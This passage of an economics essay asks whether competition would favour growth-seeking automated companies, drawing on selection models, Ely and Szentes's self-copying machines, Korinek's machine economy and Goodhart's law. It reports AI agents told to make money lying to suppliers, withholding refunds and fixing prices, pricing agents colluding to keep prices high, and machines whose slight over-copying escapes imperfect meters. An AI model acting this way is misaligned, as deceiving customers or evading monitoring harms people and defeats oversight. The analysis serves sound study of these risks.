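One possible fix is to give each future year's capacity a weight, with later years counting for less, but somebody would have to choose the weights. Ruth and Tom didn't have to, because their aim was money and they could use the 8% interest rate to work out what next year's money was worth today. No market provides a rate like that for comparing a battery company's capacity in 2030 with its capacity in 2050. A person would therefore still have to do the goal-setting that the growth objective was supposed to replace. They would have to decide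 which quantity should grow, over what period and how much else to sacrifice for it, and decide again if the world ever had enough batteries.

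## Whether competition would select growth-seeking companies anyway

Premise 4 is that competition would fill the economy with growth-seeking companies whatever their owners preferred, because companies that keep their earnings expand while the others fall behind. If this is right, it hardly matters that Ruth and Tom would rather own a company that maximises market value.

Economists have argued about this kind of selection since 1950. Their models support part of the premise, since the companies that survive are often not the ones that do most for their owners. But the models differ on which companies survive, and growing as fast as possible can bankrupt a company.

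### Selection without intention

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Before long, everyone still driving is on that road, and an observer might call them wise, though they were only lucky. Moving the petrol to a different road would change the pattern of traffic even if no traveller changed direction.

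A company that makes a profit survives, whatever its managers were trying to do, and one that keeps losing money disappears. To survive, a company doesn't need the highest possible profit, only enough to do better than its actual competitors. Alchian compares imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation and positive profits to natural selection.

His example about wages comes closest to premise 4. In it, wages rise, and every employer truthfully says that this doesn't affect how many people he employs. Companies that already use few workers per machine now have lower costs than the rest, so more of them survive and the average company ends up with fewer workers. Growth-seeking companies could fill an economy in the same way, even if no owner changed their mind.

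But survival is weak evidence that a company's goal was a good one. Alchian borrows a thought experiment from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops once both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years about a hundred pairs are still playing, and if they leave the game to their heirs, a dozen or so remain after a thousand. A company that has lasted a century may likewise owe its survival to luck.

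Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that businesses that act as if they were maximising returns will prosper and expand, while others lose resources. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) quotes this passage and disputes it. If Friedman was right, economists could assume that companies maximise profit without asking what managers think about. But that would count against premise 4, because a company that maximises returns to its owners turns down the $100 million battery plant and a growth-seeking company builds it, so competition can't favour both.

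### Why the best company for owners may fail

Dutta and Radner modelled Friedman's claim mathematically and got the opposite result. The company in their model has a stock of capital and earns an uncertain amount in each period. The manager decides how much to pay out and how much to keep, and the company fails if its capital runs out.

In the simplest version, the company earns m a year on average, the variance of its earnings is s (the square of their typical swing), it pays out w a year, and it starts with capital y. As long as m is greater than w, its chance of never failing is

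1 − exp(−2(m − w)y ÷ s)

Suppose the battery company earns $10 million in an average year, with typical swings of $10 million either way, and starts with $10 million.

| Paid to owners each year | Chance of never failing |
|---|---|
| $10 million or more | None |
| $8 million | 33% |
| $6 million | 55% |
| Nothing | 86% |

A manager who maximises the value of payouts keeps all the company's earnings until reserves reach some limit, because reserves protect the company against bad years. Beyond the limit, another dollar of reserves adds less than a dollar to the company's value, so she pays out the rest. Dutta and Radner prove that such a company is certain to fail eventually, because its reserves never exceed the limit and a long enough run of losses will use them up.

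Dutta and Radner also consider a manager who maximises earnings and ignores payouts. She would never pay the owners anything, because every payment brings failure closer. They reject this as a definition of profit because investors would get no return. But her policy is close to what a growth objective would require, and the last row of the table suggests that it helps a company survive.

But surviving and growing are different goals. Suppose the company could switch to a safer business that earns only $6 million in an average year, with typical swings of $5 million. With no payouts, switching would raise its chance of never failing from 86% to 99%. A manager told to grow as fast as possible would stay in the riskier business because it expands faster on average. The company most likely to survive in Dutta and Radner's analysis instead chooses the business with the highest ratio of average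 earnings to variance, so it can look overly cautious.

Companies also need investors to get started, and investors won't fund one that promises them nothing. In the model, some companies could make each dollar worth, say, $1.50 to investors when the market requires only $1.10. Their managers can attract money while offering investors less than the full $1.50, and can use the difference to build larger reserves. After a long time, practically all the survivors are companies like these, which pay their owners something but less than they could.

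The result assumes that returns fall as a company gets bigger, that every available business carries some risk, and that nobody rescues a company that has run out of money. The last assumption matters most here, because a payout-maximising company that could cheaply raise new money after a bad year could keep small reserves with less risk of failure. Dutta and Radner say that allowing for takeovers may or may not change their results much.

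In contrast, Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and natural selection in markets*, find that selection does favour profit-maximising companies. Even so, the economy's long-run behaviour in their model differs from what economists predict when they assume that every company maximises profit. Because respectable models have conflicting results, premise 4 can't rest on a general claim that competition selects the right goal, or even the same goal every time.

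### Which investors take over

Investors face selection too, because those whose wealth grows fastest end up owning more of the market. Blume and Easley (2007) observe in *Market Competition and Selection* that most economic models assume investors have correct beliefs and maximise expected utility, meaning their average satisfaction across the possible outcomes. Correct beliefs alone don't ensure that an investor's wealth grows.

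Suppose that in half of all years a venture returns $2.50 for each dollar invested, and in the other half it returns nothing. An investor who wants the highest average wealth should invest everything every year, since each dollar becomes $1.25 on average, but she will lose it all in the first bad year. An investor who always puts in half his wealth multiplies it by 1.75 in a good year and by 0.5 in a bad one, so after one of each he has 87.5% of what he started with. One who puts in a sixth multiplies his wealth by 1.25 and then by about 0.83, which leaves him with about 4% more than he started with.

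One sixth is the best share for long-run growth. The general rule is to maximise the average logarithm of wealth, and anyone who follows it will almost certainly overtake people who stick to any other fixed share. This holds only if the odds stay the same, the investors know them, and everyone spends the same fraction of their wealth. An investor who spends less has an advantage, which fits premise 4 quite well. But "grow as fast as possible" could mean either the rule that takes over the market or the one that ends in ruin, and somebody would have to know which to specify.

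### Winning by hurting rivals

These examples leave out companies large enough to move prices. Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* shows that such a company can gain an advantage over its rivals by giving up some profit, if doing so makes them lose more.

Suppose two battery makers each sell 20,000 batteries a year at $60, and each battery costs $40 to make. Each company makes a profit of $400,000. One of them then expands to 25,000 batteries, which pushes the price down to $55. Its profit falls to $375,000, but its rival's falls to $300,000. If the company with less money is more likely to fail in the next recession, the one that expanded has improved its position even though it earns less than before.

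Schaffer calls this "spiteful" behaviour, though a software manager told to maximise capacity would do the same without considering its rival. This is probably the best argument that competition could reward growth for its own sake, and it applies mainly to industries with a few large companies.

### Machines that make machines

The economists Jeffrey Ely and Balazs Szentes describe an automated economy in which selection acts on the machines inside companies. Even though every company seeks profit and people own everything, machines that copy themselves too much can leave people with nothing to consume.

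*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models machines that use electricity to make consumer goods and more machines. Each machine's software contains a number that sets how many copies the machine makes before it switches to consumer goods, and each copy inherits that number. People decide how much electricity each machine gets, so they can always unplug it.

Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 units of electricity in each period, and a machine that receives e units makes 4e ÷ (1 + e) things before it wears out. With 1,000 machines, each gets one unit and makes two things, a copy of itself and a consumer good. People get 1,000 consumer goods, which is the most this economy can provide.

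Now a software error produces a machine that makes 1.1 copies and 0.9 consumer goods. What happens next depends on what people can see.

If companies can read the software perfectly, prices can stop a faulty machine that copies itself too much from spreading. Suppose consumer goods and units of electricity cost $1 each, and nobody will pay anything for the faulty machine. A company that runs one earns 90 cents from consumer goods and spends $1 on electricity, so it does better to unplug it. But if ordinary and faulty machines sold for the same price, companies would have no reason to prefer the ordinary ones, and the faulty ones would multiply even though everyone could identify them.

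If people can't tell the machines apart, all of them sell for the same price and get the same amount of electricity. The faulty type then grows by 10% each generation, while ordinary machines only replace themselves. Ely and Szentes prove that the only stable outcome is one in which every machine puts everything it makes into copies. In the example, 3,000 machines share the electricity, and each makes exactly one copy. No machine makes consumer goods, so people get none, and unplugging some of the machines wouldn't help.

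### When people can see almost everything

Ely and Szentes's main result is that the outcome is the same when people can measure machines' behaviour very accurately but not perfectly. Suppose a meter records how many copies a machine makes, with an error of up to 0.1 either way, and large errors are rarer than small ones. An ordinary machine makes one copy, so its reading is never above 1.1. If a reading is higher, people destroy all of that machine's copies.

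If the chance of a meter error falls steadily to zero at 0.1, a machine that makes 1.05 copies gets caught about 12.5% of the time. Its line shrinks, because 1.05 × 0.875 is about 0.92. A machine that makes 1.01 copies gets caught only 0.5% of the time, so its line grows, because 1.01 × 0.995 is about 1.005. A more accurate meter lowers the threshold below which lines can grow, but doesn't remove it. Even with a meter ten times as accurate, the line of a machine that makes 1.0001 copies still grows.

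This is clever and rather alarming, but the proof establishes which outcomes are stable and doesn't include a timescale. A faulty type that starts as one machine in a million would need about 2,800 generations to become as common as ordinary machines with the first meter, and about 276,000 with the better one. People could also stop relying on single readings. A 1% excess is hard to see in one machine but easy in the records of a million machines, and the model's market never uses those records.

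| Assumption in the model | What happens if it changes |
|---|---|
| People see machines' behaviour only imperfectly | With perfect sight, prices can keep over-copying machines from spreading |
| People control the electricity | Machines that could take it for themselves would be harder to contain |
| The electricity supply is fixed | Doubling it in the example gives 6,000 machines in the end and still no consumer goods |
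| Each machine follows one simple rule | Ely and Szentes expect more flexible software to find more ways to spread |
| Very large measuring errors are very rare | If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, destroying copies after high readings would stop even slight over-copying |
| Software errors pass to the copies | If people checked each copy against the original and corrected it, there would be nothing to select |

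Ely and Szentes don't analyse the last two rows, which rest on arithmetic and common sense. Accidental copying errors seem less worrying than deliberate changes, because it is easy to compare a copy of the software with the original. If a company keeps retraining its software, the new version is supposed to differ from the old one, and checking that it differs only in the right ways is much harder.

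Hadfield and Koh describe the result as a stark failure of the first welfare theorem, under which a competitive market, given certain conditions, leaves no way to make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. The failure gives premise 4 some support, because the machines that survive have something like a growth objective that nobody chose. But this happens inside companies that all seek profit, so the model doesn't show that a company told to grow would beat one told to make money.

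### Companies are bad at having children

Evolution needs things that copy themselves, differences between them, and some way for those differences to affect which survive. Gwern Branwen argues in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that companies have the last two but lack the first. If companies copied themselves well, the descendants of one superbly run company from fifty years ago might now run every industry. But spin-offs often lack whatever made the parent good, and successful companies tend to get sluggish with age.

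Sidney Winter raised a related objection to Alchian. If a company maximises profit by accident, its rivals can't easily learn to do the same. Imitation is therefore a poor way of passing on successful behaviour, and selection among today's companies is probably too weak to make them all pursue any single goal.

Software could make selection among companies much stronger, because the companies described in *What fully automated firms will look like* could copy their culture and knowledge exactly. A growth objective would be even easier to copy, since it might be only one line in a file. But exact copying also removes differences between companies. If a thousand companies run the same software with the same goal, competition may favour the one with the best location, which wouldn't select for any particular goal.

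Branwen also claims that planning inside a company needs an outside test. Bankruptcy is an unbiased test but gives very little information, because it comes after millions of decisions and doesn't show which were wrong. So companies use faster measures, such as the number of daily users, and risk pursuing figures that don't lead to profit. Profit and loss then slowly correct this mistake.

AI researchers have built the same arrangement on purpose. Branwen describes a DeepMind project in which 30 software agents learned to play capture the flag in a video game. Each agent learned quickly from points it earned during a match, but it could collect points and still lose. The researchers replaced agents that did badly in matches with altered copies of better ones, and this selection slowly corrected what the agents had learned to value.

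A growth target is one of the fast measures. A manager who builds capacity at a loss can report excellent figures for years before bankruptcy stops her, and Branwen notes that a company as large as Sears can take decades to fail. But the $100 million battery plant leaves its owners poorer without making a loss, so bankruptcy may never correct the mistake. Competition therefore seems much better at removing companies that make losses than companies that waste money while staying solvent.

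### How long a takeover would take

Arithmetic shows how much premise 4 depends on speed. Suppose every company earns 10% a year on its capital. Some reinvest everything and grow by 10% a year, while the rest pay three percentage points to their owners and grow by 7%. The companies that reinvest everything start with 1% of all capital.

Each year, their capital rises by a factor of 1.10 ÷ 1.07, or about 1.028, relative to everyone else's. They start with one dollar for every 99 that the others have, so they need to gain by a factor of 99 to reach half:

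years = ln(99) ÷ ln(1.10 ÷ 1.07) ≈ 166

Suppose automation makes everything ten times as fast, so that the two kinds of company grow by 100% and 70% a year. The faster rate is close to what Binder calculates for a fully automated economy that consumes very little. The companies that reinvest everything would then reach half of the total in about 28 years.

| Years from the start | Their share at 10% against 7% | Their share at 100% against 70% |
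|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 5% |
| 28 | 2% | 49% |
| 100 | 14% | Almost 100% |
| 166 | 50% | Almost 100% |

In the slow case, other business conditions are unlikely to stay the same for 166 years. In the fast case, someone could found a company and live to see companies like it dominate the economy. People who dismiss premise 4 because competition has never produced this result may be relying too much on ordinary growth being slow.

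The companies that pay their owners don't disappear in either case. After 166 years of growth at 7%, they would have about 75,000 times their starting capital. Limited supplies of ore and land would slow growth long before then, and companies would have to outbid one another for what was left. Pueyo expects companies that pay nothing to households to win then. They would have more money to bid with, although a company that had built many plants like the $100 million one might have less.

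The calculation also assumes that a company never changes its goal. Suppose that each year, companies holding 3% of the growth-seekers' capital start paying their owners, perhaps because they have a new chief executive or have run out of good projects. The capital that still follows the growth objective then grows by only 6.7% a year (1.10 × 0.97 = 1.067), which is slower than their rivals' 7%, so the growth-seekers never take over.

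Ordinary companies may well change their goals that often, since successful ones normally start returning cash as they mature. A software manager with a fixed objective would keep the same goal. So besides saving people the trouble of setting goals, fixing the objective provides the heredity that selection needs and helps to make premise 4 true.

### People can change who wins

Investors can narrow the difference in growth between companies that pay their owners and companies that seek growth. If owners put half of what they receive into new companies that also pay their owners, the combined capital of such companies grows by 8.5% a year instead of 7%. The growth-seeking companies then need about 335 years to reach half of total capital. If owners reinvest everything, the difference disappears, although the owners still decide where the money goes. Investors can also refuse to finance growth-seeking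 companies or, where the law allows, buy them and change their goal, as the managers in Marris's theory feared. Neither works well against a company that finances itself and has no shares for sale.

Governments can change which companies do best. A law that made every company pay out 30% of its profit would make both kinds grow at 7%. Taxes on retained earnings could have a similar effect, depending on how well companies avoided them. Antitrust law is of limited use, because breaking up a growth-seeking company may just create two growth-seeking companies with the same total capital. It could still make the kind of price war that Schaffer describes less rewarding, by leaving each company with less power over prices.

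People also choose which AI systems to build and buy. *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's claim that natural selection favours AI over humans, argues that selecting AI systems resembles breeding domestic animals. Breeders can favour obedience and docility, so even intense market competition needn't produce selfish machines. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), by a co-author of that reply, reports that the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels broadly agree.

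The comparison with breeding is a useful reminder that people can influence selection, but a dog breeder can see which puppies bite. The buyers in Ely and Szentes's paper also want well-behaved machines, but they fail to get them because some bad behaviour is too slight to see. Buyers may also want things that are bad for everyone else. Hadfield and Koh point out that a seller could do well by offering pricing agents that keep prices high when several competitors use them. Each buyer would be choosing sensibly, but their customers would pay more.

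*The Selfish Machine* accepts that the danger would be grave if superintelligent AI systems reproduced without human supervision. A company with a fixed instruction to grow and copy itself could come close to that, especially if its owners stopped paying attention because they thought setting goals was no longer their job.

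## Whether an economy can run without human customers

Premise 5 is that automated companies wouldn't need human buyers, because they can buy from one another. Otherwise they would seem to have nobody to sell to, since most people would eventually have little money to spend if companies that pay nothing to households took over the economy.

Many people find it hard to believe that an economy could run without human customers. The economist Laurence Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, asks what happens when no one can afford to buy what robots produce. The Sanders Senate office's *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?* criticises the heads of the AI companies for not trying to answer much the same question.

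An economy without human customers could have two problems. Companies may be unable to sell what they make, which is a shortage of demand, or they may sell everything without benefiting anyone, which is a lack of purpose. In the Great Depression, factories stood idle while millions of people badly needed what they could have made, so demand was short but the purpose of production was obvious. In Alexander's ascended economy, companies sell every truck battery they make, but the system as a whole serves no purpose.

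### Too many coconuts

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas illustrates the shortage of demand with an imaginary island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts, using nets and ladders that belong to 10 owners. The workers spend all their wages on fish and coconuts. Each owner eats 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and doesn't want any more.

When somebody invents nets that fish by themselves, the workers move to the coconut groves and output rises. Then somebody invents a coconut harvester. The workers have no other jobs to move to, so they earn nothing and buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 fish and coconuts a day, but the owners want only 200, so most of the machines stand idle.

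Imas also works through a larger economy. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they earn, and owners spend 20 cents. People also buy a basic amount whatever their income, and companies make only what people buy, so:

output = basic consumption ÷ (1 − share of each extra dollar that people spend)

Before AI, workers receive 60% of all income and spend 90% of each extra dollar, while owners receive 40% and spend 20%. Together they spend 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62 of each extra dollar. With basic consumption of 38, output is 38 ÷ 0.38 = 100. AI then cuts the workers' share to 5%, which lowers total spending to 0.235 of each extra dollar. Goods become 30% cheaper, but people already have most of what they want, so basic consumption rises only to 40. Output falls to 40 ÷ 0.765, or about 52, although the economy could produce far more than before.

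This calculation leaves out the 80 cents that owners don't spend. In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, Albrecht objects to a similar scenario on these grounds. Owners save the money, their savings pay for investment, and the hundreds of billions of dollars that technology companies spend on data centres are also demand.

Imas accepts that investment could fill the gap, and adds it to a second version. Before AI, investment takes 15% of output. To keep output at 100 afterwards, it would have to take more than half. He doubts companies would build so much when they expect so few customers, and interest rates might not be able to fall far enough to persuade them. In that case, output drops to about 37.

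A company with a growth objective would buy more harvesters even if the island's coconuts were already rotting on the ground, because harvesters count as capacity. The makers of harvesters would then have plenty of orders. The shortage of demand arises because investors want customers, so a growth objective could remove it without giving the workers any coconuts.

Imas doesn't expect AI to shrink the economy, because workers' share of income would have to fall very far, rich people keep finding new things to want, and governments would probably act first. He suggests a national fund that owns shares in companies and pays every citizen a dividend. Fornaro and Wolf (2026) stress in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* that they aren't predicting a slump. In their model, a central bank can turn a slump into a boom by cutting interest rates, unless rates would have to go below zero.

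### Why companies might not protect their customers

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why competing companies probably wouldn't keep enough workers employed to buy their products, even if they saw the danger.

Suppose ten companies sell similar goods. A worker costs each of them $100 a day, and software that does the same job costs $80. A worker who loses the job makes up $30 of the wage from other sources and would have spent half of the remaining $70 on the ten companies' goods, so their combined sales fall by $35. The company that replaced the worker saves $20 but loses only a tenth of those sales, or $3.50. If all ten companies replace a worker, each saves $20 but loses $35 of sales.

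Even if every company understands that replacing workers means losing customers, each can still do better by replacing its own workers, whatever the others do. In the basic model, owners spend nothing on the companies' goods. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that letting owners spend some of their profits on these goods reduces the problem but doesn't necessarily remove it. An economy could therefore lose most of its human customers without anyone choosing that outcome.

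### People and machines on the same land

In *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), the economist Anton Korinek calls it a fallacy that "humans are necessary to provide demand for goods". He thinks economists have been too quick to treat people as agents and machines as objects.

*Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) describes people and machines in the same terms. Both absorb resources that they need to maintain themselves, improve or multiply, and both supply services in return. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," Korinek says in Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, but he argues that the economic function is the same.

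On this view, part of today's economy already serves machines. In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, Korinek (2019) uses American figures for 2018, when human consumption took 68% of GDP and investment took 18%. He treats investment as the share that machines absorb, and thinks 18% is too low because companies record much of their machines' upkeep as running costs. The figure may also be too high, since some investment goes into homes.

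Korinek then asks which combinations of people and machines an economy could support permanently. He calls the best of these combinations a frontier, because beyond it there can't be more people without fewer machines, or more machines without fewer people. An invented example in the form he uses shows how it works. An island has a fixed amount of land, each person and each machine needs one unit of output a year to keep going, and a machine does four times as much work as a person. Output is:

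output = √(1,000 × (people + 4 × machines))

Without machines, the island supports 1,000 people. With them, it could support any of these combinations:

| People | Machines | Yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| 1,333 | 667 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| 500 | About 3,080 | About 3,580 |
| None | 4,000 | 4,000 |

The first 667 machines increase the number of people the island can support by a third. Adding more machines after that reduces the number. If a machine did only as much work as a person, every machine, even the first, would take the place of one person.

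Even when nobody lives on the island, there is enough demand, because the machines produce 4,000 units a year and use all 4,000 to keep themselves running. A buyer must use goods and have the means to pay for them, but doesn't have to be a person. The island also produces the most when it has no people, so ranking outcomes by output alone would put this one first.

The division depends largely on who owns the land. With 1,333 people and 667 machines, people own all of it. Each person earns a quarter of a unit by working and gets the other three quarters as rent, while each machine earns exactly enough to cover its upkeep. Korinek says one could even regard such machines as free, though "emancipated but broke". With 4,000 machines and no people, the machines or the companies that run them own the land. A person who arrived looking for work would earn an eighth of what she needed to live.

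Korinek considers what happens as machines keep getting more productive, and finds three conditions under which people could survive: people keep all the land and other scarce resources, machines have no use for the resources that people's food and other goods require, or machines need something that only human labour can provide. A fully automated economy has no need for human labour, and it is hard to imagine a food supply that uses no land or energy, so people would probably have to keep ownership of the land and other scarce resources to survive.

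This proves that a machine economy is possible in a simple model with only one good. Real machines need thousands of different parts in the right proportions, and the model doesn't show how likely such an economy is. Korinek suggests that machines could gain resources by being more productive or more patient than people, or by taking them. Companies can already own land, so a company's machines wouldn't need property rights of their own. Korinek treats large technology companies as an early example, since they absorb a lot of resources and their shareholders have little control.

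### Taxing a machine economy

People could still benefit from an economy that didn't need them as customers. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) describes a hypothetical economy in which an AI entity owns all the capital and makes all the investment decisions. People in it have no jobs and own nothing, so they can consume only what the government collects in tax.

Korinek and Lockwood compare the tax to a harvest, because whatever the government takes this year can't grow for next year. In the simplest version, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which Korinek and Lockwood put at about 4%.

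Suppose the entity has $100 billion of capital, which grows by 20% a year before tax. A 4% tax on the resulting $120 billion raises $4.8 billion in the first year and leaves $115.2 billion to grow. A 20% tax raises $24 billion but leaves $96 billion, so the capital shrinks every year. By the tenth year, the lower rate raises more money each year than the higher one. Under a growth objective, the best tax rate would be zero, because what people consume doesn't count towards the objective.

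Korinek and Lockwood say their model could describe an industry whose few owners already have almost everything they want to buy. The owners in Imas's economy also have almost everything they want, but his economy shrinks while Korinek and Lockwood's grows. Theirs grows because the owners reinvest their profits, whereas most of Imas's owners see no point in building machines without customers. Whether an economy needs human customers therefore depends a good deal on why its companies invest.

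### Two companies that need no one else

*Ascended Economy?* gives a simple example of how separate companies could come to supply one another, which Korinek's island doesn't cover. The example is a closed production loop, in which companies supply one another's inputs and can continue without selling anything to a person. One company uses steel to make mining robots, and the other uses mining robots to make steel. Each accepts money, or the other's product if it is cheap enough. They could keep trading until they had filled the universe with steel and mining robots, even if nobody else wanted either.

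The payments can balance without human customers too. Suppose steel costs $1,000 a tonne, and a robot takes 10 tonnes to build and sells for $12,000. In a year, the robot company buys 1,200 tonnes for $1.2 million and builds 120 robots. It sells 100 to the steel company for $1.2 million and keeps 20 to expand its own factory. If the steel company started with 300 robots and 30 wore out, it now has 370. Both companies have grown, and each has as much money as it started with.

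Alexander doubts that such a loop would form on purpose, since he expects every company's customers and owners to trace back to people. A rich person could pay for one, but he can't see why anyone would want to. The remaining possibility is an accident, as when two pricing programs raised the price of a book about fly genetics above $20 million. Running a steel industry is far more complex than mispricing a book, though, and he doesn't know whether a whole economy could form a loop by accident.

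Alexander also suggests that companies could drift away from human purposes through a long chain of suppliers. If a hundred companies stand between a mine and a shopper, and each serves the next one's needs slightly badly, the mine may end up serving nobody. If each company preserves 99% of the original purpose, 37% is left after a hundred steps. At 95% per step, less than 1% is left. His real example is a plan to build floating platforms halfway between New York and London to let traders exploit tiny delays between the two markets. He isn't sure whose needs that would serve.

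A growth objective would make a loop much easier to form. If a steel company's software has to increase capacity and people can't afford steel, the software would have good reason to look for a customer that pays in robots, or even to finance one. A loop might therefore form because an owner asked for endless growth, even if nobody wanted a loop for its own sake.

### Paying for the next robot

A loop also has to finance its own expansion, and automation can reduce the savings that pay for it. Imas describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which old software competes with new programmers. Wages eventually fall by 25%, so workers save less. Because their savings pay for buildings and machines, the stock of these shrinks by 65% in one simulation. National income first rises by 7.8%, then falls to 4.2% below its starting point. The outcome is better when people save a much larger share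 of their wages.

An economy stops depending on workers' savings when it reaches what *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* calls breakaway. Suppose output is 100, workers earn 40, and owners earn 60 and save half of it. If automation needs 35 of investment, the owners' savings of 30 aren't enough. Now suppose more automation reduces output to 95, raises the owners' income to 75 and raises the investment needed to 37. The owners now save 37.5, so the economy no longer needs workers' savings, even though it has shrunk. Companies that keep all their earnings would reach this point sooner than owners who spend part of their income.

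Some people expect an automated economy to keep serving humans. One such scenario is named after "Autofac", a 1955 Philip K. Dick story about self-replicating factories that deliver endless consumer goods. In the scenario, people remain the only customers, and governments keep them spending by paying a basic income from public investments in companies. The scenario also assumes that if part of the economy began to produce only for itself, it would collapse like any other bubble.

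The comparison with bubbles works if people own the companies, because the owners will eventually want money out. It is less convincing for two companies that finance themselves and have no outside shareholders, since nobody is waiting to sell. They could still fail if they ran out of ore or some essential part, but having more human customers wouldn't fix that shortage.

### Letting shoppers set the target

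A loop that never runs out of buyers or money may still be useless to everyone. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (McAllester, 2026) proposes that an economy without workers or human managers should aim to maximise what people buy, with each good weighted by the price they pay for it. Under this objective, goods that only companies use, such as engines built into new cars, have no value of their own.

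But if steel has no value of its own, a steel company needs some other way to decide how much to make. McAllester takes his answer from the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich, who developed a method for planning production in 1939. The best plan implies a value, called a shadow price, for everything that companies use. A good's shadow price is how much more people could consume, measured at the prices they pay, if the economy had one more unit of that good.

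Let p be the price that people pay for a good and λ its shadow price. A good that people buy has only a p, and one that only companies use has only a λ. Then, for every process that runs:

sum over all goods of (p + λ) × (amount made − amount used) = 0

At these prices, every process that runs breaks even, and no unused process would make a profit. McAllester shows that a plan meets his test for the best plan if and only if such prices exist.

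Suppose an economy has 1,000 tonnes of ore a year. As in the earlier steel example, each robot can turn 4 tonnes of ore into steel a year, and a tenth of the robots wear out each year. A new robot takes 10 tonnes of steel, so making a tonne of steel uses up one fortieth of a robot. A tonne of steel makes 10 bicycles, for which people pay $100 each. That makes steel worth $1,000 a tonne, a robot $10,000 and ore $750 a tonne.

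| Process | What it uses | What it makes | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steelmaking | A tonne of ore ($750) and a fortieth of a robot ($250) | A tonne of steel ($1,000) | None |
| Robot building | 10 tonnes of steel ($10,000) | A robot ($10,000) | None |
| Bicycle making | A tonne of steel ($1,000) | 10 bicycles ($1,000) | None |
| Washing-machine making | 2 tonnes of steel ($2,000) | A washing machine ($1,500) | A $500 loss, so it doesn't run |

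Each company's software needs only data on its own technology and these prices. If people have enough bicycles and will now pay only $50 for one, the bicycle maker can no longer afford steel at the old price. Washing machines now make the best use of steel, so its price settles at $750 a tonne, and the bicycle maker stops production. Nobody has to send the steel company a new plan. McAllester notes the irony that a Soviet economist showed how competing companies could reach the best plan by seeking profit.

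If people stopped wanting more goods, prices would fall to zero, and so would the value of steel, robots and ore. The objective would then give the companies no reason to keep the mines running.

At the original bicycle price, McAllester's economy makes 7,500 bicycles a year and keeps 250 robots to mine the ore. A company told to grow by maximising its number of robots would turn all the steel from the same ore into robots, leaving no bicycles for people. Its fleet would eventually reach 1,000, of which 750 would have nothing to mine. A better growth target might count only working robots, but it still wouldn't count bicycles.

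### What prices miss

McAllester admits that his objective has serious limits. A rich person's purchases count for more than a poor person's, even when the poor person's needs are more urgent. He thinks prices would reflect people's values better if everyone had the same basic income. His test also rules out only small improvements, so a very different plan might be much better.

A related problem is that a good has no price until somebody offers it to people. If companies used all the steel themselves, they might never find out that sculptors would pay $2,000 a tonne for it.

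The calculation also covers an economy at only one moment and assumes that production processes scale up perfectly. In practice, the software would have to keep measuring prices as technology and people's wants changed. McAllester worries that it could gradually stop serving people while pursuing this objective, and he doesn't claim to have a solution. The model also leaves open how much people should give up now to have more later, which any economy that builds machines has to decide.

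Most of these problems also affect a growth objective, which isn't meant to measure what people want. But McAllester's objective depends on people having an income, which it can't provide. People in the example spend $750,000 a year on bicycles, which is what the year's ore is worth. If they own the ore, they can sell it each year to pay for the bicycles, without earning any wages. If a growth-seeking company owns the ore and people have no other income, they can't pay anything for a bicycle, and the objective gives the software no reason to make one.

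## What happens when a company pursues a proxy with no one checking

Growth could still be a reasonable proxy objective even if nobody wants it for its own sake, because it has roughly followed something people do want. Companies that sell more batteries, for example, have often been the ones making batteries better or cheaper. But a company with a fixed growth objective would pursue this proxy permanently, using very capable software, and nobody would check whether it still matched what people wanted.

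Researchers have worked out in some detail how proxies fail when no one is checking. Early evidence also comes from AI agents that were told to make money. Some of them lied to suppliers, withheld refunds and fixed prices.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical patterns tend to break down once people rely on them for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but the idea spread. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces how Keith Hoskin reworded it and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. The usual version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

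Suppose the battery company tells its software manager to raise revenue, and the manager has 1,000 plans to choose from. Under 999 of them, the company earns between $1 million and $10 million by selling people batteries they want, and the benefit to people equals the revenue. Under the remaining plan, two subsidiaries sell the same batteries back and forth, which adds $500 million of revenue and benefits nobody. The manager examines a random sample of the plans and adopts the one with the highest revenue.

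| Plans the manager examines | Chance it adopts the circular scheme | Average benefit to people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | $5.5 million |
| 10 | 1% | $9.1 million |
| 100 | 10% | $8.9 million |
| 500 | 50% | $5.0 million |
| 1,000 | 100% | Nothing |

At first, a wider search helps people because the manager finds better honest plans. People do best when it examines about 30 plans. Beyond that, the best honest plan it finds hardly improves, while the chance of finding the scheme keeps rising. The instruction and the plans are the same in every row, so the harm comes entirely from the manager searching more widely.

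The scheme does this much damage because its revenue overstates its benefit by $500 million. If the revenue figures were only slightly misleading, a thorough search would still find a good plan. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies this with the model M = G + ξ, in which the measure M equals the real goal G plus an error ξ. When the errors follow a normal distribution, very large errors are extremely rare and Goodhart's law is weak. But when huge errors are common enough compared with huge real benefits, a higher score among the top scorers goes with a worse result. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls the opposite case, in which large real benefits are more common than large errors, "benign" because pursuing the measure remains useful.

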